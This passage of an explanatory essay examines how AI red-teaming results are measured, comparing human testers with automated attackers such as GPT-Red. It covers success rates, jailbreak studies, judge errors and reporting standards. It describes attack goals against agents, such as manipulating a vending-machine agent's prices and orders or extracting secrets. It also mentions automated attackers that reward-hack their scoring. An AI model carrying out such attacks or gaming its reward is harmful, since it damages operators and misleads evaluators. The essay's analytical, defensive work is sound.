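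1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.20

which gives a p of about 1.5% per attempt. That is roughly in line with OpenAI's own figure of less than 4% for indirect injections, and about thirty times its figure for direct ones. The benchmark used different tasks and attackers, so the match may be partly luck. It does show that an attacker with no connection to GPT-Red's training can still get through fairly often. It doesn't test whether GPT-Red is a better attacker than a person, which would need a new contest.

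### What would make a fair comparison?

The table sets the three studies side by side.

| Study | Target | Attempts allowed | Feedback | What counts as a success | People | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Agents, most of them with a published defence, in 29 scenarios | People: as many as each chose. Search: one run of up to 800 queries | People: the agent's reasoning and actions, and a verdict. Search: the target's outputs and numerical scores | Anyone in the crowd, or the single run, breaks the scenario | 100% | 69% |
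| Mulla and colleagues | 30 challenges, mostly on older models | No fixed limit; an average of 8 per manual session and 472.5 per automated one | The model's replies | One user eventually solves one challenge | 47.6% | 69.5% (people with scripts) |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.1 in a private copy of the arena | People: not disclosed. GPT-Red: repeated tests on the target | People: not disclosed. GPT-Red: a record of what the target did | A successful attack, either per scenario or on average | 13% | 84% |

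Even under identical conditions, comparing two success rates would not show whether people find failures that programs miss. That requires counting the scenarios that people break and the automated attacker does not. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, there were about nine of these among the 29 scenarios. For GPT-Red, they could make up anywhere from none to 13% of all scenarios, because the 13% that people broke might all be among the 84% that the program broke or all among the 16% that it didn't. In the second case, adding people would have raised the total to 97%. OpenAI could settle this by publishing which scenarios each side broke.

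A fair test of people against an automated attacker would use new scenarios that neither had practised on. Both would attack the same version of the same model, with the same rule for success and the same feedback, including any scores or probabilities. The organisers would recruit a fixed number of experienced people, have each of them try every scenario, and run the automated attacker several times. They would then report results for the best person, the average person and the whole group, and for one run of the automated attacker and all its runs combined.

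They would still have to decide what an equal budget means. Suppose a skilled tester costs $100 an hour and makes 20 attempts an hour, or $5 per attempt, while the program's attempts cost 5 cents each. With $1,000, the tester could make 200 attempts and the program 20,000. Giving both sides 200 attempts would favour the person, who thinks for longer about each one, and giving both $1,000 would favour the program, especially if its training costs don't count. Both choices are reasonable, but a developer with a fixed budget should care more about the comparison by cost, and one whose system blocks an account after a few suspicious messages should care more about the comparison by attempt. Reporting results at several budgets would help both developers.

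### What people can still contribute

In all three studies, researchers set the goals for the search, GPT-Red and the contestants. The studies therefore could not measure the ability to notice a problem that nobody had specified, as testers did when GPT-4o replied in an imitation of their voices. An attacker rewarded for leaking data will not report that kind of problem.

GPT-Red's attack on a vending machine shows how people and an automated attacker can divide the work. An AI agent runs the machine, which the company Andon Labs installed in OpenAI's office, and takes customers' orders over a chat service. OpenAI staff set three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get the agent to order something worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then achieved all three on the real machine. It found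 the attacks through a lot of trial and error without help, but people had to think of the cancelled order as a harm worth testing and build the simulation.

OpenAI has also used a model to suggest goals for an automated attacker after a person has named a general area, such as illegal advice. This probably works well for harms that people have written about extensively. It is less likely to help with harms that depend on how a particular hospital or bank works, because the staff there may have knowledge that the model lacks.

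Knowledge of a field also matters for judging results. In GPT-Red's jailbreak training, an automatic judge scores each reply by how close it comes to a "maximally harmful" answer. Without knowing what such an answer would contain, a judge may mistake useless laboratory instructions for dangerous ones because they sound confident, or overlook a short correction to one step that a criminal needed. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks that develop over several turns of conversation. People with relevant expertise are probably most useful in these areas for now, though OpenAI plans to extend the training to all three.

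Automated attackers also exploit mistakes in their own scoring, which is called reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the defender had instructions never to use special symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a successful attack. Nasr and colleagues had an attacker that learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Without such checks, a developer may spend weeks fixing failures that don't exist and train the model to refuse requests in Chinese.

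Programs are better than people at repetition, and the two can work together fairly easily because GPT-Red responds well to examples and general advice about strategy. A tester might notice that the email assistant described earlier trusts messages that look like calendar invitations. The program could then turn this into several hundred attacks and test which ones work, and a person could read a sample to check that the failures are real. If the program's attacks all start to look alike, that is a good time to bring in new testers.

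Nasr and colleagues urge companies to keep using human red teams and to tell them exactly which defences are in place, since a real attacker may find out anyway. They wrote this nine months before GPT-Red appeared, and the case for having people type variations by hand has since weakened. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside testers alongside the program. Most other developers have to keep using people, because they can't get GPT-Red and few could afford to train an equivalent. They can still run a search like the one Nasr and colleagues used, which builds on open-source software. Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers who design a defence to spend some time attacking it by hand, because they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses.

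## What does a red-team result measure?

OpenAI's figures of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know exactly what they count. But even a fully documented exercise produces several success rates. In the earlier example of ten testers attacking a chatbot, the rate was 2% per attempt, 80% per tester and 60% per scenario.

All three rates are correct. The 2% rate matters most to a company that blocks an account after one suspicious message. If attackers can keep trying, the 80% rate is a better guide. Developers repairing the system mainly need to know which scenarios failed.

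### One attempt and many attempts

The calculation used earlier for a crowd of attackers works for any number k of independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, each tester in the example had an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, close to the actual 80%. Each of the five scenarios received 200 attempts, so by the same formula each should have had a 98% chance of failing at least once, yet two never did. Those two were probably much harder than the others. A large gap between the formula's prediction and the actual result suggests that success rates vary widely around the average.

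Repeating attacks on real agents has raised the success rate by less than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) repeated its attacks. Three independent attempts at 57% would already have given 92%, so some of the attacks probably failed nearly every time.

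### The human tests in IH-Challenge

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives enough detail to try the formula on real testers. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to follow an order of priority when its instructions conflict. The system's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text from tools such as a web search comes last. In a typical task, a high-priority instruction tells the model to keep a PIN secret or to reply only in a certain data format, and the attacker tries to make it do otherwise. A short program checks the reply, so nobody has to judge whether it was harmful.

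The researchers recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from high school diplomas to PhDs. They assigned each worker ten combinations of a system and a task type to attack. There were 19 task types and three systems (GPT-5-Mini, the hardened version, and the hardened version with a monitor that checked its replies). Workers who succeeded at a combination split a prize of $30 for every worker assigned to it, usually $510. This made hard tasks more rewarding and discouraged workers from sharing their methods.

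The table compares the reported results with the formula. An assignment here means one worker attacking one combination. This seems to be what the paper calls a task, since there were only 57 combinations.

| System | Assignments | Average attempts per assignment | Success rate per attempt | Assignments broken, from the formula | Assignments broken, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 1.5% | 39% | 36.2% |
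| Hardened version | 265 | 52.39 | 0.4% | 19% | 11.7% |
| Hardened version with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 0.2% | 8% | 7.1% |

For the hardened version, for example, the calculation is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^52.39 ≈ 19%

The formula gives too high a figure in all three rows. Rounding could explain the gap in the last row, because a reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which gives a range of 6% to 10%. Rounding can't explain the other two, because the same calculation gives 38% to 40% for GPT-5-Mini and 17% to 21% for the hardened version, and the actual results fall below both ranges.

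Another cause is that workers made unequal numbers of attempts. A worker's hundredth attempt adds less than the first to the chance of at least one success, because an earlier attempt may already have worked. If half the workers made 5 attempts at the hardened version and half made 100, the average would still be about 52, but the formula would give 17.5% instead of 19%.

Differences in difficulty between assignments can have a much larger effect. Suppose the hardened version never fails on four-fifths of the assignments and fails on 2% of attempts on the rest. The average failure rate is still 0.4% per attempt, but workers would break only about 13% of assignments, close to the actual 11.7%. The true pattern is surely more complicated, but the example shows that unequal difficulty alone could explain most of the gap.

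The definition of the per-attempt rate may also matter. GPT-5-Mini's reported rate is 1.5%, but one success per broken assignment would give 36.2% / 32.84, or 1.1%. Perhaps some workers succeeded several times on the same assignment, or perhaps the researchers averaged the rates for individual assignments, so that someone who won on the first try and stopped counted as 100%. Either would make the formula's figure too high, and Guo and colleagues don't explain which happened. They also don't explain why the table covers 804 assignments when 127 people with ten each would make 1,270.

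The training clearly helped, whichever rate one uses. Workers made about 60% more attempts per assignment against the hardened version and still broke a third as many assignments. But how robust the system looks depends on the unit counted. The paper's introduction reports that robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, counted by assignment. Counted by attempt, it rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. Counted by task type, it would look much worse. About 14 workers attacked the hardened version on each type, and if each had an 11.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 82% of the types. The real share is probably lower because some types were harder than others, but the paper doesn't report it.

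### Time to the first failure

Counting attempts gives a careless message the same weight as an hour's work. Researchers can instead measure how long people need to make the system fail. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was physically injured. The researchers wanted to know whether adversarial training could make the classifier's failures extremely rare.

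The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 excerpts, mostly from fan fiction, and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each kind of attack.

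To measure the effect, the researchers had contractors attack both the original classifier and the final one. In the main test, which used the tool, each contractor received a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which it was. Other people checked that each successful passage described an injury. The table gives the average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

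| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

The time contractors needed to beat the classifier depended on their tools as well as on the system. Adversarial training roughly doubled that time both with and without the tool, but the tool nearly cancelled the gain. A contractor with it needed 26 minutes against the final classifier, only slightly longer than a contractor without it needed against the original.

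The researchers calculated the figures with the tool by dividing the total time by the number of successes, so these are not literally times to the first failure. This is sensible because it includes the time of people who found nothing. Suppose ten testers have an hour each. Four succeed after 15 minutes and stop, and six never succeed. The successful testers average 15 minutes to the first failure, but the group spent 420 minutes on four successes, or 105 minutes per success.

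How much a doubling matters depends on the attacker's patience. If failures turn up at a steady rate and the average time to find one is T, then

chance of at least one failure in time t = 1 − e^(−t/T)

An attacker without the tool who gives up after half an hour would have a 78% chance of succeeding against the original classifier and a 49% chance against the final one. If the same attacker kept trying for eight hours, they would almost certainly succeed against both.

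The time measure detected an improvement that a large static test set did not. The researchers labelled 100,033 new excerpts that nobody had written to fool the classifier, 2,447 of which described an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of those 2,447, and one of the versions in between missed three.

Even so, the researchers were a long way from their goal. Contractors could still make the final classifier fail in under half an hour with the tool. Their passages were often borderline, such as ones that only implied a death, but the researchers found failures with direct injuries when they used the tool themselves. The classifier may also have learned partly to recognise the contractors' style, as models did with the people who wrote examples for Adversarial NLI. The model was small even for 2022, and Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to do considerably better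 without solving the underlying problem.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a similar measure for current models, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold increase in this time for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the time at roughly 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others. According to the talk, companies have made models robust to only some kinds of misuse, so a model that looks very secure against those may be jailbroken in ten minutes for another.

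### When success rates can't be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and must estimate them accurately. They found jailbreak studies that make a mistake much like comparing the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on the old one.

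In their main example, the inventors of a jailbreak method reported that it succeeded on 89% of forbidden questions put to a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, while a rival method succeeded on 31%. For their own method, the inventors collected 392 replies to each question, had a program select the most promising one and checked whether that was a success. For the rival they collected one reply. If a single reply has just a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time:

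1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%

The new method may still be better, but these two figures can't show it. A fairer test would have given both methods the same number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment to see how much repetition contributed. The method changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They found that a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, but more randomness raised the chance of at least one success in 49 replies. More randomness made a harmful reply less likely for many questions, but it also gave a small chance of one to some questions that previously had none. Over 49 tries, a small chance per reply adds up to a large chance of at least one success.

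They then asked a small version of Llama 2 the forbidden questions from another study, 50 times each, with no jailbreak. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the questions. The best of that study's 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% in about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the best jailbreak worked only slightly better than repeating the question.

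Some of the questions labeled forbidden were also not clearly forbidden. One category had ten questions that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them. They judged seven to be borderline and two to be allowed. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe, even though by their judgment only one answer clearly broke the rules.

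This argument applies only to rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept that single examples of a flaw are valuable. Ranking systems or methods by the number of examples is a problem, however. The earlier comparisons of people with automated attackers have this problem because each side had a different number of tries.

### If a red team finds nothing

A red-team exercise is much harder to interpret when nobody finds a flaw. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* warns that red-teaming can show that a weakness exists but not that none does, so a result only describes what happened under certain conditions. The rule of three, which estimates the highest plausible failure rate after a series of trials with no failures, doesn't help much because testers don't choose their attacks at random.

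A different set of attacks can produce a very different result. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When CAISI and British red-teamers developed new attacks for the updated model, the attack success rate rose sharply.

It would be wrong to conclude that a clean result is worthless, though. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If the team would find such a flaw 80% of the time and finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to

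(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular flaw, and the team would find that flaw only 20% of the time if it were there. A clean result then lowers the chance only to 44%. Finding nothing is real evidence that the flaw is absent if a strong team had plenty of time to look, but very weak evidence if the testers were a few hurried volunteers. Organisers rarely know how often their team would find a flaw, but they could get a rough idea by planting a known one and counting how many testers find it.

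### Different testers, different results

Who the testers are also affects which flaws they find. Feffer and Sinha examined six exercises, including tests of DeepMind's Gopher model and the public event at DEF CON in 2023. Crowdworkers and visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay with topics where they could easily get harmful replies, so harder topics may have gone untested. Experts in some of the other exercises had six or seven months, but the companies chose whom to invite. None of the six exercises gave a large crowd both plenty of time and open instructions.

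*Organization Matters* found similar limits inside companies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls for more research on red-teaming as labour that particular people do in particular institutions. An evaluation is supposed to be repeatable, but a second red team with different jobs, languages and incentives may well find different problems.

Differences between testers are mostly an advantage for a team looking for unknown flaws, so it makes sense to hire several different teams. They are a problem for measurement, but random assignment can reduce it. In Redwood's main test, contractors received a classifier at random each day, so differences in skill could not easily explain why the final classifier took longer to break. More skilled testers might have broken the earlier and final classifiers in 5 and 10 minutes instead of 13 and 26. The measured times therefore apply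 only to similar testers, but the finding that the final classifier was harder to break is easier to trust.

### When the judge is wrong

Each success rate also depends on whoever or whatever decides that an attack succeeded. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. On average,

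observed rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks and mistakes 16% of failed ones for successes, so the observed rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the observed rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

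When attacks seldom work, even a fairly good judge can produce a misleading success rate. If the true rate is 1% and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, the observed rate is 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the recorded successes are actually failures, while the successes the judge misses lower the rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

One remedy is to have people check every recorded success, as Nasr and colleagues did. Where that would take too long, researchers can check a sample, estimate t and f for each system separately, and solve for the true rate:

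a = (observed rate − f) / (t − f)

A third possibility is to set only tasks that a simple program can check, as Guo and colleagues did. They left out jailbreaks because no program could score them objectively. Such tasks give clear results about PINs and data formats, but they don't measure whether a reply would help someone hurt another person.

A measured failure rate can't be corrected if people disagree about what counts as a failure. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and Sinha classified, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaking private data. If two reasonable judges disagree about whether a joke is a failure, there is no true failure rate to estimate until someone writes down a rule. The rule won't settle the moral question, but it lets readers see what was counted.

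### The charge of security theater

A company can announce that it has red-teamed a model without saying who took part, what they tried or what it changed afterwards. This is largely what Feffer and Sinha mean by "security theater". All six exercises they examined found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half published specific examples, none gave its full cost, and it was often unclear whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Feffer and Sinha suspect that internal teams have too much at stake to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce it.

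But in all six, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A release doesn't prove the exercise was for show, because the developer may have fixed the problem or reasonably judged it minor. The exercises also date from 2023 or earlier, and Feffer and Sinha could study only what companies had made public. Their criticism applies most strongly to the way companies use red-teaming in public. A developer could answer it by saying before the test which result would delay the release. If no result would, the testing can still improve the model, but it doesn't safeguard the release decision.

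Critics also complain that red teams test too narrowly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current efforts concentrate on technical weaknesses in the models and neglect much of what computer security has learned over decades. Microsoft's red team partly answers this criticism in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which acknowledges the scepticism about red-teaming and describes the team's work as imitating real attacks on complete systems, not just testing the model. This shows that red teams can work more broadly, though not that teams outside Microsoft do.

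### Social harms

Some harms can't be seen in any single conversation. Suppose an assistant advises 60% of men and 50% of equally experienced women to ask for a higher salary. Each reply looks reasonable, so a tester who tries to provoke a bad one will probably notice nothing. Finding the difference takes hundreds of matched conversations, and people may still disagree about whether it is unfair.

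Friedler, Singh and colleagues attended the 2023 red-teaming event at DEF CON and argue in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023) that red-teaming works well when everyone can agree that the testers have found a flaw, and badly when the goal is contested, as fairness is. One of the event's 21 challenges asked participants to extract a hidden credit card number. It drew more than 2,000 submissions, and more than 1,000 of them succeeded. Those successes were indisputable, but they are little evidence of what happens when a bank or a school uses a chatbot. The organisers had also fixed all the challenges in advance, which left no room for problems that nobody had thought of.

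Friedler and colleagues recommend keeping red-teaming but combining it with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation. They also recommend committing money and staff to repairs before testing starts. Findings from one method can guide another. For example, if a woman notices that the assistant keeps advising her to be modest, she hasn't measured a bias, but auditors can then test for one.

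*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) followed up with 26 interviews and observation at three public events. The MacArthur Foundation's summary of the work, *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, says that red-teaming can be more effective when it shapes a system still in development. That would help especially with social harms, because a filter added late can block a credit card number but can't correct questionable assumptions about who deserves a loan.

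### What a report has to state

Feffer and Sinha end their paper with questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a red-team exercise. The table combines the most important of these with points from Chouldechova, Friedler and their colleagues.

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The version of the system and its active safeguards | The released product may behave differently |
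| The threat model | Testers may have had more or less access than a real attacker |
| Who the testers were, who chose them and how they were paid | Other people might have found other failures |
| Hours and attempts for every tester, including those who found nothing | A low success rate may only mean that people gave up early |
| The rule for success, who applied it and how often they were wrong | Errors in judging can look like differences in safety |
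| The unit of each rate and the number of tries it covers | A rate for one try is not comparable with a rate for 392 |
| Kinds of harm that nobody tested | Readers may otherwise take silence for a clean result |
| What the developer changed, and whether people attacked it again | A repair may stop only the attacks that prompted it |

A usable summary can be short, as in this example: "Twenty paid security specialists each spent ten hours attacking the release version of the email assistant, with all filters on. They made 6,000 attempts, and 30 (0.5%) made it forward private mail. Nine of the 20 testers succeeded at least once, in four of 12 scenarios. Two people checked every success. The testers used only English." Readers could disagree with the company's decision to release the assistant, but they would know what the testers had done.

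Publishing a log with one row per attempt would be better still. Each row would give an anonymous number for the tester, the system, the scenario, the time and the verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a misleading comparison because nobody kept such detailed records. With the log, readers could calculate whichever rate they needed and see whether a few testers or a few easy scenarios had produced most of the successes. The log wouldn't have to include the text of any attack, so it would give little help to anyone who wanted to copy one.
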